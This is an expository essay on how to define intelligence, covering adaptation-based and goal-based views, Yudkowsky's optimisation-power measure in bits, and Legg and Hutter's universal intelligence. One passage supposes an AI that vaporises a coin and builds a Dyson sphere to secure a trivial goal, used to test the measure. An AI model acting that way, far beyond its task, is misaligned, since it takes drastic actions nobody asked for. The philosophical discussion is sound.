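# How to Define the Power of Intelligence: Active Optimisation and Passive Adaptation

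## The question and the concepts it needs

Intelligence has no agreed definition, but most proposals lean towards treating it either as the power to steer the world towards outcomes that a system prefers or as the ability to adjust to the world as the system finds it. For example, a fox adapts to winter by growing a thick coat, while a person on the same hillside changes their surroundings by building a house with a stove. Both stay warm, so a judge who looked only at how well each suits its surroundings would have trouble telling them apart.

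The person differs from the fox in two ways. The person changed the surroundings, while the fox changed itself. The person also worked towards a warm room that did not exist yet, and would have done something else had stone been scarce or the winter mild. The first difference is probably not the essential one, since stitching a coat would have been just as clever, and a spruce tree shades the ground and changes the conditions for every plant beneath it with no cleverness at all. The two differences often occur together, so people tend to confuse them, but a definition of intelligence could be based on either. The fox and the person are equal if the definition measures fit with the surroundings, but the person is well ahead if it measures steering towards a preferred outcome. In that case, somebody has to say whose preferences set the direction and how much of the warmth would have come about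 anyway.

### An old disagreement

Neither idea is new. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer defined life in 1864 as "the continuous adjustment of internal relations to external relations", a phrase that *American Pragmatism, Evolution, and Ethics* (2017) traces through his later work. He applied the definition to minds too. *Introduction to William James* explains that, for Spencer, an organism comes to know its environment in order to adjust to it, and the more closely a mind corresponds to its environment, the more perfect it is. The American psychologist William James objected in 1878 that this made the mind passive, able only to conform to an environment it could not change. He wrote that "the knower is an actor", and later took pursuing future ends and choosing the means to them as the mark of mind.

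John Dewey (1916), in *Education as Growth*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, argued that adaptation is as much a matter of fitting the environment to our activities as of fitting our activities to the environment. By his account, a tribe that manages to live on a desert plain has adapted, but mostly by putting up with things as they are.

The same split appears in the roughly seventy definitions that *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers from reference works, psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers. Some define intelligence in terms of adjustment or adaptation. The psychologist S. S. Colvin held that people possess intelligence insofar as they have learned, or can learn, to adjust to their environment. R. Pintner wrote of adapting adequately to "relatively new situations in life", and Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern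 intelligence test, wrote of adapting oneself to circumstances. The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation by a system that has too little knowledge and too few resources.

Other entries define intelligence in terms of goals. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Ben Goertzel defined it as achieving complex goals in complex environments, and Ray Kurzweil's definition also requires making the best use of limited resources, including time. Psychologists tend to emphasise adjustment and AI researchers goals, but J. P. Das, a psychologist, defined intelligence as the ability to plan and structure behaviour "with an end in view". Many entries emphasise neither, such as Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking".

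Collecting more definitions would not settle the matter, because each side can fit the other's concept into its own account. *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* reports that several contributors to a 1921 symposium, including Colvin and Pintner, named adaptation to the environment as the purpose of intelligence, and it treats learning and reasoning as means to that purpose. Legg and Hutter instead define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which they have also turned into a formal measure called universal intelligence. They leave adaptation out of their definition because, they argue, success across many environments already implies the capacity to learn and adapt.

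The psychologist Robert Sternberg has tried for decades to combine the two ideas. Sternberg (1984) argued that people ordinarily adapt to their environment first. If it suits their values, aptitudes or interests badly, they may try to shape it, and if that fails they may select a new one. A person who feels the cold can get used to it, build a house or move south. Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, gave a reason for including shaping and selection. Cockroaches have adapted very well, surviving for roughly 300 million years, but few people would call them clever. He suggested that this is because their ability to shape and select environments is so limited.

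The broader definition does handle the cockroach example. However, once shaping and selecting count as adaptation, the definition covers nearly everything that someone who sees intelligence as steering would call intelligent, and the dispute becomes how to judge success. In the article that discusses cockroaches, the standard is biological survival, so people who invent technologies that poison the air show low adaptive intelligence, however well they do on tests. In a book chapter from the same year, *The Augmented Theory of Successful Intelligence*, Sternberg's standard is instead achieving one's own goals in life, within one's culture, by adapting, shaping and selecting. An engineer whose coal plant runs exactly as she intended may meet her own goals and still do badly by the standard of survival.

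### What "adaptation" can mean

"Adaptation" can mean two things. *Adjustment* is a change in a system during its lifetime that fits it to its surroundings. An *adapted trait* is a feature that exists because earlier selection favoured it, whether or not its bearer can change. When a fox's coat thickens in autumn, the thickening is adjustment, and the inherited machinery that causes it is an adapted trait. A polar bear's white fur is an adapted trait that involves no adjustment. A fox that learns which farmyard has a dog has adjusted, but its descendants don't inherit what it learned.

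The two senses of adaptation are easy to confuse. Sternberg uses "narrow adaptation" first for the biological process, in which natural selection acts on heritable variation, and then, a few paragraphs later, for changing oneself to fit the environment. Cockroaches' three hundred million years of survival is good evidence of the biological process but very weak evidence that any one cockroach can change its behaviour.

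Biologists usually picture the individual as having little part in the first process. In this picture, which Levins and Lewontin (1985) describe in *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, new variations arise without influence from the organism, and external forces then determine which variants survive. An adapted trait is therefore something that happened to a lineage. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, reports a related objection that the journeys of migrating birds are a successful adaptation but partly inborn. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, go further, saying that if survival or the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Under a definition that doesn't specify which kind of adaptation it means, an animal can get credit for what happened to its ancestors.

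### What "active" can mean

"Active" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, a system is active if it affects its surroundings, as nearly everything does. The spruce shades the ground, and the fox's body heat melts the snow it sleeps on. In the strong sense, a system is active if it acts *because of* the effects its action will have. The person with the stove is active in this sense because they worked in order to get warm.

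The strong sense is harder to define than it sounds. An effect comes after its cause and cannot produce it, so something already present has to stand in for the effect. For the builder, that is an expectation of a warm room. For the fox, it is at best a history. Foxes whose coats thickened in time left more young, so the coat-growing machinery exists because of what earlier coats did, although nothing in this fox anticipates winter. People disagree about whether such a history is enough for the strong sense, and much depends on the answer.

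A rough test is to change the conditions and see what happens. If day length alone triggers a fox's winter coat, a fox in a cold room under summer lighting will keep its thin coat, whereas a builder who runs out of firewood will burn peat or leave. A single good result is much weaker evidence. Chen illustrates this with an experiment in which children could have more marshmallows if they waited. A child who ended up with more may have foreseen the gain, or may have wanted the sweets at once and chosen badly, and the number of marshmallows would be the same either way.

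### Eight outcomes

The formal definitions use a few concepts, and one example can illustrate most of them. A traveller reaches a cold hut with a heater that has three switches, each either up or down. The eight settings give eight different night temperatures, from 0 to 21 °C. These temperatures make up the *outcome space*, the set of all results that could have occurred in the situation.

A *preference ordering* ranks the outcomes from worst to best. This traveller prefers warmer to colder, but the ordering doesn't include how strongly. A *utility function* adds that information by assigning numbers to the outcomes. In the table below, the step from 9 to 12 °C adds 40 points and the step from 18 to 21 °C adds only 5, perhaps because the traveller can sleep at 12 °C but not at 9.

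| Night temperature | Utility | Default probability of this outcome | Default probability of one at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | 100 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3 |
| 18 °C | 95 | 1/8 | 2/8 | 2 |
| 15 °C | 80 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| 12 °C | 60 | 1/8 | 4/8 | 1 |
| 9 °C | 20 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 0.68 |
| 6 °C | 10 | 1/8 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| 3 °C | 5 | 1/8 | 7/8 | 0.19 |
| 0 °C | 0 | 1/8 | 8/8 | 0 |

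The extra information matters when there is risk. A traveller offered a sure 12 °C or a coin toss between 21 °C and 0 °C cannot decide from the ordering alone. With utilities, the traveller can choose the sure 12 °C, because it is worth 60 and the toss is worth 50 on average. Adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the choice. For example, doubling every utility and adding 7 gives 127 for the sure 12 °C and 107 for the toss.

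Where the preferences come from is a separate question. Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, grants that goal-based definitions let an observer judge a system by its outward behaviour, but adds that they give no general criterion because the measure of success depends on the task.

The *default distribution* gives the probabilities of the outcomes if the system under study had not acted, or had acted at random. The table uses the random version, in which someone sets each switch by tossing a coin, so each of the eight outcomes has a probability of 1/8. An event of probability *p* measures −log₂ *p* *bits*, so each extra bit halves the probability. *Optimisation power* is the default probability, measured in bits, of an outcome at least as good as the one reached. For the best outcome, this probability is 1/8, or three bits. Two outcomes are at least as good as 18 °C, so for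 18 °C it is 2/8, or two bits. Optimisation power depends on how the outcomes are ranked, not on their utilities.

The choice of default, however, can change every number in the last column. Suppose the default is a traveller who does nothing, in a hut where all the switches are off and the night would certainly be at 0 °C. Every warmer outcome then has a default probability of zero and is worth infinitely many bits. If earlier guests instead left the heater on full half the time, the same warm night, reached with the same skill, is worth one bit.

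*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If an outdoor thermometer has eight equally likely readings and the heater has its own fixed setting for each, the reading and the setting share three bits. They share none if the setting is unrelated to the reading.

### Seven cases

Seven systems, some of which hardly anybody would call intelligent, make good tests, because each causes trouble for at least one definition.

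- A ball rolling into a valley settles at the bottom from almost any starting point on the slopes. A definition that looks only for reliable arrival at the same end will let it in.
- A random walker takes each step in a direction that chance picks. Now and then it lands somewhere excellent, and a score based on one result rewards the luck.
- A thermostat turns a heater on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It responds to the very effect it produces, which looks a lot like the strong sense of "active", yet the householder picked the temperature.
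- A bacterium swimming towards sugar changes direction less often while the concentration is rising. Chen counts it against adaptation-based definitions that they may admit bacteria, and Sternberg's three moves do not obviously shut this one out, since swimming to sugar is a way of selecting an environment.
- Natural selection, the process by which some heritable variants outlast and outbreed others, has produced eyes and wings without a plan. A definition that requires an agent with goals must either exclude it or stretch the word "goal" a long way.
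- A chess program can beat strong players and do nothing else. Legg and Hutter note that brute-force search can do most of the work in chess, and that trying a vast number of solutions might eventually succeed without much intelligence, so results alone may flatter the program; if it never learns, a definition built on adjustment gives it no credit at all.
- A human engineer plans, learns and rebuilds her surroundings, and any definition that ranked her low would be in trouble. The difficulty is one of accounting: she works with inherited tools and other people's mathematics, and a measure has to settle how much of the finished bridge is her doing.

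## Intelligence as hitting small targets efficiently

The last column of the hut table uses a measure that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, developed in a series of blog posts in 2008. He started from a puzzle about prediction. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will go at any junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and every turn were different.

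Yudkowsky can predict that he will reach the airport without knowing where the drive begins. He only needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get him there. Most forecasts instead start from the present and calculate forward, as an astronomer does when using the planets' current positions to work out where they will be next year.

Yudkowsky makes the same point with chess. He is too weak a player to tell Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, from an ordinary grandmaster by their moves. For either player, he would guess the move that looks best to him. His belief that Kasparov is better must therefore be about how the game will end. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on final positions in which Kasparov has won. Similarly, *Optimization* (2008) notes that it is much easier for an opponent of Deep Blue,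 the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, to predict that the program will win than to predict where the pieces will stand at the end. On a billiard table, by contrast, there is normally no way to know where the balls will stop without following every collision.

On this view, a mind is powerful if knowing what it wants is enough to roughly predict the outcome. A poor chess player can therefore recognise a great one without a theory of how either of them thinks.

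Readers soon found systems with predictable outcomes that few people would call clever. One wrote that a pinball's path off the bumpers is very hard to calculate, but everyone knows the ball will drop into the hole at the bottom. Others answered that this forecast still depends on knowing how the ball moves at each step. It tends to roll down from wherever it is, and a raised rim around the hole would change the forecast. Water flowing under gravity also never goes uphill a little so that it can run further down later, whereas a driver may head away from the airport to reach a faster road.

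The thermostat is harder to dismiss. A commenter who knew control theory pointed out that anyone can predict the temperature of a room with the thermostat set to 20 °C without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The commenter thought the drive to the airport was the same kind of case and not mysterious. That seems right. If intelligence required only predictable ends reached by unpredictable means, a thermostat would be intelligent, so Yudkowsky also needs to say how much steering a system does, and how widely.

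### Counting the bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* gives the recipe for "how much". Take the outcome space, the system's preference ordering and the outcome that it reached. If the space has *N* equally likely outcomes by default, and *K* of them rank at least as high as the one reached, then

optimisation power = log₂(*N*/*K*) = −log₂(*K*/*N*).

If the outcomes are not equally likely by default, the combined default probability of the *K* outcomes replaces *K*/*N*. As in the hut example, a different default would change every figure.

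One commenter tried the formula on a puzzle with eight states, of which six are equally bad, one is better and one is best. A solver that ends in the second-best state scores log₂(8/2), or 2 bits, and one that reaches the best state scores 3 bits, as in the hut example. A solver that ends in any of the six bad states scores 0, however hard it worked, because all eight states are at least as good.

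The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when the targets are very small. A one-in-a-million target is worth about 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. One of Yudkowsky's much more extreme examples is a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange them would produce a wooden cart, let alone a car. The Corolla scores highly even though faster and safer designs exist, because it and those designs together make up a minute fraction of the arrangements.

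The count covers only what the preferences rank. If one switch decides whether the world survives, and nobody knows which way it is set, forcing it to the safe position counts as one bit. The same amount of disorder has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat, but this doesn't reduce the count because nobody cares about the photon. A commenter wondered whether some other mind might care only about the photon and regard the switch as an accident. The formula allows this, because the preference ordering is an input that somebody has to supply. An observer who doesn't know the ordering has to infer it from behaviour, and Yudkowsky accepts the inference only where it shortens the description of what happens.

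The ordering also has to be free of cycles. If a system trades C for B, B for A and A for C again, we can't count the outcomes that are "at least as good" as a given one. Changing choices don't always indicate a cycle. As one reader remarked, a prisoner who can have food, water or a good book every few hours will not pick the same one each time.

Bits from independent tasks add up. A solver that finds the best state of the eight-state puzzle twice has reached one of 64 joint outcomes, for a score of 6 bits. This bothered the commenter who had proposed the puzzle, because the solver was no stronger on the second run. They suggested using the total to measure the optimisation done and the average score per run to measure power. A solver that leaves the puzzle in the second-best state with probability *p*, and otherwise in the best, has a power of 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 − *p* bits.

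Averaging also makes the score less sensitive to luck, but pure luck still averages above zero because no outcome has a negative score to offset the lucky nights. The eight scores in the hut table average about 1.09 bits, so a traveller who sets the switches by tossing coins would score that much per night in the long run. An average is evidence of skill only if it is above that level.

A high score doesn't prove that there was an optimiser either. Another commenter pointed out that if every optimiser that might be around would score at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against there being one, even though its default probability is only 1 in 1,024. The formula measures how surprising a result would be without optimisation, but judging whether there was an optimiser also requires knowing how likely the result would be with one.

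### From power to intelligence

Yudkowsky does not equate intelligence with optimisation power. He defines it as *efficient cross-domain optimisation*, which adds two conditions.

The definition includes "efficiently" because measuring power alone would favour brute force. One reader of *Optimization* observed that, if the number of attempts, the time and the resources don't count, the best method is usually to try every possibility and keep the best. This gets the maximum score on any finite problem whose solutions a program can check. Yudkowsky suggested dividing the power by the resources used. By that standard he calls evolution stupid, even though it produced butterflies, which people cannot yet build.

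The term "cross-domain" distinguishes intelligence from specialised skill. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky remarks that bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither animal worked out its skill from scratch or could work out the other's. People can do both, along with many things their ancestors never did. No mind can do well in every conceivable domain. The "no free lunch" theorems show that, averaged over all possible problems, no search method beats any other. A commenter named Toby raised this and asked which domains Yudkowsky had in mind. The choice matters because a list of mostly board games would favour very different minds from a list of mostly carpentry tasks.

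In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, he wants a definition that separates what a thing does from what it resembles. Anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, he notes, but knowing this doesn't help anybody build an aeroplane. He finds the same fault in the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation. The definition should also give quantities, as lift does for flight, rather than only a yes or no, and it should not be specific to humans. He compares using an IQ test to designing an aircraft with a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon.

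He also wanted to compare minds that want different things. Rarity is a better measure for this than average utility, because a one-in-a-million result is equally rare whatever the mind wanted. Utilities have no fixed scale, so one mind's 80 can't be compared with another's 40. An observer should also be able to recognise intelligence by watching a system, without assuming from the start that it has a utility function, fixed or otherwise.

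The definition should also count creative shortcuts as intelligent. Removing the opponent's queen by hand is illegal in chess, but in most of life a similar shortcut is a good idea. The definition should also match common sense at the extremes. It should give a very high rank to a builder of a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy, but not to anything that, given hands and the wish to make a simple wooden cart, would still fail.

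Yudkowsky also wanted an operational test, but gave it up because it conflicts with shortcuts and with comparing different utility functions. He accepts that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for a real-world problem, and treats the exact calculation as an ideal for rougher methods to approximate, as statisticians treat perfect updating on evidence.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky's view had changed little by 2025, when he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. They divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the book's online supplement, explains that the two differ in how objectively they can be graded.

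The same standard applies to all predictions. A forecaster gives each possibility a probability, and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens. Under this rule, forecasters get the best average score, by their own estimate, when they report the probabilities they believe. If the score were the probability itself, someone who thought rain 80% likely would do best to claim 100%, which scores 0.8 on average, while reporting 80% for rain and 20% for no rain scores only 0.68. Under the logarithmic rule, claiming 100% brings an infinite penalty if the day stays dry. The total score is also the same whether the forecaster treats the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two. Minds that start from the same information will therefore tend to agree as they get better at predicting.

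Steering has no such standard, because someone has to choose the destination. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and Bob likes pineapple, a pineapple pizza on the table means that Alice steered badly or that Bob steered well. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled, even though they are working towards opposite outcomes.

The division helps distinguish causes of failure that the bits formula treats alike. A driver who misses the flight may have been wrong about the roads or may have planned badly, and the outcome is the same. But prediction and planning are hard to separate in practice. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that predicting the physical world well can require planning experiments.

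*Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* is more cautious about definitions than Yudkowsky was in 2008. It recommends treating "intelligence" as a label for a natural phenomenon that nobody yet understands well, and it applies the label based on what a system can do, regardless of how the system works inside. The stock market predicts short-term share prices better than nearly anybody, and the chess program Stockfish steers chess games better than any human, but the two share almost no machinery with each other or with a brain.

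*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accuses them of building their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. The accusation has some merit. If intelligence means success at steering, then a more intelligent system achieves more of its goals by definition, and no evidence is needed to show it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a machine that could steer the world would matter just as much if we called its ability something else. That is a good reply about the machine, but it doesn't show that the quality people admire in a clever person is the same thing as getting one's way.

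### Easy strings and hard songs

Toby's other objection was that a harder task can score fewer bits than an easier one. One program has to output ten million bits so that no two neighbouring bits differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. Another program has to output ten million bits that sound like a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more than two strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits. Yet producing a pleasant song takes much more work than printing ten million zeros, which needs only a few lines of code.

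Toby guessed that there were millions of times more acceptable songs than acceptable strings. But making a target a million times larger lowers the score by only about 20 bits out of ten million, so the string would score slightly higher than the song. The problem is that the measure barely distinguishes two tasks that any programmer would rate very differently. Toby also brought up the travelling salesman problem, the hard task of finding the shortest route through many cities. If a version of it had ten million bits of output and exactly two acceptable answers, solving it would score the same as printing zeros.

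Yudkowsky replied that the string looks easy to humans because they see at once that a short program will solve it, and don't notice the effort of thinking of the program. A mind that could only submit random guesses to a tester and be told "yes" or "no" would find the string harder than the song. Another mind might miss the pattern in the string but find songs effortless. He concluded that how impressive a feat looks to humans is a complicated quantity that depends on how humans search, and that optimisation power is a simpler ingredient of it.

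Another commenter answered that the tester could report how close each attempt came. A program could then correct the string a few bits at a time, and the string would again be easy to find. Both commenters are right about the searcher they had in mind. The difficulty of a task depends on the searcher and on what it can learn during the search, and the number of acceptable answers doesn't determine either.

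A commenter named David had made a similar point with hills. On a single hill, a walker who always goes up will reach the top. In a mountain range of the same size, the same rule will probably leave the walker on a minor peak. But if each landscape has one highest point, reaching it counts for the same number of bits in both. Yudkowsky replied that David wanted to measure effort, whereas the bits measure only the size of the target. This reply preserves the measure of power, but everything David and Toby were asking for then has to be covered by the definition of "efficient".

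In another example, the AI's goal is too modest. Suppose that an AI wants only that a certain coin not land heads the next time anyone flips it. The coin would fail to land heads slightly more than half the time anyway, so success is worth slightly less than 1 bit. The AI might vaporise the coin and then build a Dyson sphere to power an endless search for signs that it had been tricked, and it would still score less than 1 bit. Yet Yudkowsky wanted his definition to rank a builder of Dyson spheres very high.

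*Measuring Optimization Power* provides material for a reply. Given a utility function and the probabilities of each plan's results, an observer can score a plan instead of its outcome by calculating what fraction of all possible plans have at least as high an expected utility. Many plans give a 99% chance that the coin won't land heads, but very few raise that chance to 99.9999999%, so a plan that does can earn a lot of bits. An observer could also score the sphere as the solution to a subproblem, since capturing a star's energy is useful for nearly any goal. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about alien machinery when he says that someone who found superconducting cables in space could admire them without knowing what the electricity was for.

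Both replies have drawbacks. To score plans, the observer must know how well each plan would work, and an observer less clever than the AI will often be wrong about that. Scoring subproblems instead requires someone to choose them.

### Money, passwords and means of action

Robin Hanson, an economist who shared a blog with Yudkowsky at the time, asked what distinguished intelligence from wealth and power, since these also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky answered that he did not equate intelligence with the raw number of bits, and that he would discuss the question along with efficiency and breadth. If money counts as a resource, a rich man who buys a house has spent a lot of it, which lowers his score per unit of resource.

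Another reader suggested that wealth is just a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone is using the work of the engineers who designed it. This explains where the cleverness in the phone came from, but it is no reason to credit the buyer with it.

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* proposed a better test for telling intelligence from wealth, which is to change an agent's surroundings without changing the agent and see what remains. A millionaire stranded on a desert island would lose their wealth but keep their intelligence, because only the intelligence is internal to them. The commenter admitted that the boundary between agent and surroundings is sometimes a matter of convention. If a person thinks clearly only after taking a certain drug, the drug could count as part of either.

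A village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account is a harder case. He can now bring about things that Einstein cannot, and his advantage lies in what he knows. He gained it without exertion, status or strength. The two added conditions don't obviously rule him out. Typing a password takes almost no effort, so he looks very efficient unless the money counts as a resource. Money is also useful in many domains, since it buys houses, medicines and chess lessons.

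The test of changing the surroundings helps if the change is large enough. In a country without the bank, the password is useless, but Einstein can still do physics. This suggests reading "cross-domain" as success in many different surroundings, not just at many kinds of goal in one. The difference is still a matter of degree, since some of what Einstein knew would also be useless elsewhere, and a measure that excluded all knowledge would exclude much of what makes people capable.

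The opposite problem arises for a mind with no means of acting. One commenter imagined a brilliant AI on a disk with sensors and a power supply but no robot arm, no network connection and no contact with people. It steers nothing, so its optimisation power is zero. But the AI may rank very high if the definition concerns what a mind *would* achieve with suitable means. This is probably the better reading, because tying a person to a chair does not make them less intelligent. However, it weakens one attraction of the view. Yudkowsky wanted to recognise intelligence by watching what happens, and this AI does nothing that an observer could see.

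### Dividing by resources

Hanson thought that dividing bits by the resources used made little sense, and a simple calculation supports him. A blind search that tries a thousand random candidates will typically find one that scores about 10 bits. With a million tries, it will typically find one that scores about 20. The method is no more or less intelligent than before, but its bits per try have fallen from about 0.01 to about 0.00002, a factor of 500, so the ratio mostly reflects the amount of resources used.

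Yudkowsky agreed that the method was naive. If one mind reaches 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another reaches 80 bits with two trillion, both have the same ratio of bits to calculations. But an 80-bit target is about a trillion (2⁴⁰) times smaller than a 40-bit one, and a blind search would gain only one bit by doubling its calculations. He suspected that the mind that reached 80 bits was much better designed.

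Hanson instead proposed a *production function*, which economists use to describe how output depends on inputs. A bakery's function gives the number of loaves for any combination of flour, ovens and hours. Its partial derivatives show how many more loaves an extra oven would add with everything else unchanged. A mind's function would give its output on a particular task for any combination of computing time, memory and other features, and intelligence would be among these features.

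Yudkowsky replied that a partial derivative also divides a little extra output by a little extra input, and he doubted that it was much less naive. Division suits things that come in interchangeable units, like flour, but ideas mostly don't. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and if he writes a unique essay by drawing on a thousand unique memories, it isn't clear how much he has used or how much he has made.

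Economists normally solve this problem with market prices. Yudkowsky objected that someone has to set the prices, and that a society with stupid hedge funds will have stupid valuations. Prices are especially unhelpful for measuring the intelligence of a whole economy, because a more intelligent economy might value everything differently. Market data on human IQ also covers only the differences between humans, so it can't be used to compare a human hedge fund manager with a chimpanzee, which was Yudkowsky's example.

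Looking inside the mind doesn't settle the matter either. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had argued that a well-run mind would spread its resources until moving a little from one task to another brought no gain, so its allocation would reveal what each resource was worth to it. But an observer trying to find out how intelligent a mind is can't assume that it is well run. If the mind treats a unit of memory as worth two units of processing, memory may really be worth twice as much, or the mind may be bad at using its processor.

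These are fair difficulties for production functions, but they don't justify dividing by total resources. Yudkowsky conceded that this division was "handwaving", a way of telling people to pay attention to resources. He wrote that he had really only established an ordering by better performance with the same resources, and that he might have to be content with a *partial ordering* of intelligences instead of a number for each. A partial ordering can leave some pairs unranked. A mind that reaches 40 bits with a trillion calculations ranks above one that reaches 30 bits with the same trillion. If a third reaches 50 bits with two trillion, we can't rank it against the 40-bit mind until somebody tests both with the same number of calculations.

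Comparing two minds at equal budgets may not settle which is more intelligent, because one may do better with few resources and the other with many. A commenter suggested that the ability to use extra resources might itself be part of intelligence. A proper comparison would need each mind's whole curve of bits against budget. If one mind's curve is higher at every budget, that mind is ahead, but if the curves cross, neither is ahead overall. Such a curve is a production function with bits as the output. Hanson's and Yudkowsky's proposals therefore fit together better than their exchange suggests, because Hanson needed a unit of output and Yudkowsky needed a way to handle inputs.

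For a given task, ordering and default, bits are a better measure of how rare a result was than points or money. They can therefore be used to rank two systems with the same tools and budget on that task. Judging how intelligent each system is overall also requires choosing a set of tasks and deciding how to weigh them, and the formula doesn't specify how to do either.

### The seven cases

The ball scores well on the formula. If the valley has a thousand equally likely patches of ground and the ball "prefers" the lowest, arriving there counts as about 10 bits. Since the ball uses almost no resources, dividing by resources would give it a very high efficiency score. Yudkowsky excludes it by a separate rule that there is no need to talk about preferences where a mechanical description predicts the result just as well. Even without this rule, the ball would fail on breadth, since a small ridge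 is enough to stop it.

Averaged over many walks, the random walker scores no better than chance.

A thermostat that reaches the best of eight temperatures every night for a year scores a total of 1,095 bits if the nights are independent. Its average is still 3 bits per night, and it cannot mend the boiler or shut a window. The bacterium likewise has some optimisation power, because it finds sugar more often than it would by swimming aimlessly, but only in a very narrow domain. Both have a low degree of intelligence, which suits a definition meant to give quantities.

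The chess program has enormous power at chess but almost none in other domains, so under the cross-domain condition it ranks well below a human in intelligence. How much intelligence it is credited with even at chess depends on whether one takes the programmers' view or the program's. Yudkowsky observed that for Deep Blue's programmers the whole program was a single piece of work, whereas the program has to find good moves afresh in every game.

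Natural selection has produced a huge range of designs, so neither its power nor its breadth counts against calling it intelligent. The judgment depends on its efficiency, the part of the definition that Yudkowsky found hardest to make exact. He argues that human engineers given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments would have made far better things. This compares the two with equal resources, as his partial ordering requires, but nobody can run the comparison.

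The human engineer ranks highest, as she should, although it's hard to say by how much. A reader of *Optimization* thought that he might build some kind of motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle on a desert island. Yudkowsky answered that this was one reason he wrote of "optimisation processes" and not just of optimisers. A nuclear power station requires an economy and a history of science as well as its builders. The bits for the engineer's bridge therefore belong to a process that includes her teachers, her suppliers and several centuries of mathematics, and the formula gives no way to calculate her share.

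## Intelligence as success in many environments

Before Yudkowsky wrote his posts, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a way to choose and weight the tasks. Their measure, universal intelligence, covers every task that a computer program could specify and gives more weight to tasks with shorter programs.

### Actions, observations and rewards

The measure involves an *agent*, which is whatever is being tested, and an *environment*, which is everything the agent deals with. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The agent replies with an action, and the environment sends the next observation and reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, "cold" comes with a reward of 0, "warm" with 1 and "hot" with 0.3. We can describe an agent completely by the probability that it gives to each action after each possible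 history, without knowing how it works inside.

The agent learns what to achieve from the reward. A tester could instead build a goal into each agent, but then the agent would have only that goal. Dog trainers use treats because they can't explain a task to a dog in words. The dog may only want treats, but the trainer can set almost any task by deciding what earns one. Similarly, the agent's goal is always to get as much reward as possible, and the environment determines what it must do to get it.

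For example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are biased, another guess may be better, so a good player keeps count of the results and adjusts the guess.

Rankings can also depend on when the rewards arrive. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, describe an environment that gives a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. One agent tosses a coin every cycle. Another chooses 0 for 100 cycles, then 1 until cycle 5,000, and tosses a coin from then on. The first agent does better early on and the second does better in the middle, but their average rewards are equal in the long run. To avoid deciding how much the near future matters, Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose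 total reward can never exceed 1, and leave each environment to determine how its rewards are spread over time.

### Weighting by simplicity

The measure includes every environment whose probabilities a program could calculate. Coin tosses qualify, because a short program can give heads and tails equal probability even though it can't predict the next toss. There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all have the same weight.

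Legg and Hutter base the weights on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print them in a loop. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because there is hardly any shorter way to give it than to write it all out. An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. The formula is

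Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π, K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. The sum runs over all environments, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on it too. If a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its next term is 58.

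The simplest explanation can still be fatally wrong. Suppose a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. "Yes" wins the note and "No" loses it. After a dozen notes any sensible player says "Yes", but the man shoots anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth. A dim player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still count "Yes" as the intelligent answer, and under their weights an agent that trusts simple patterns scores well on average.

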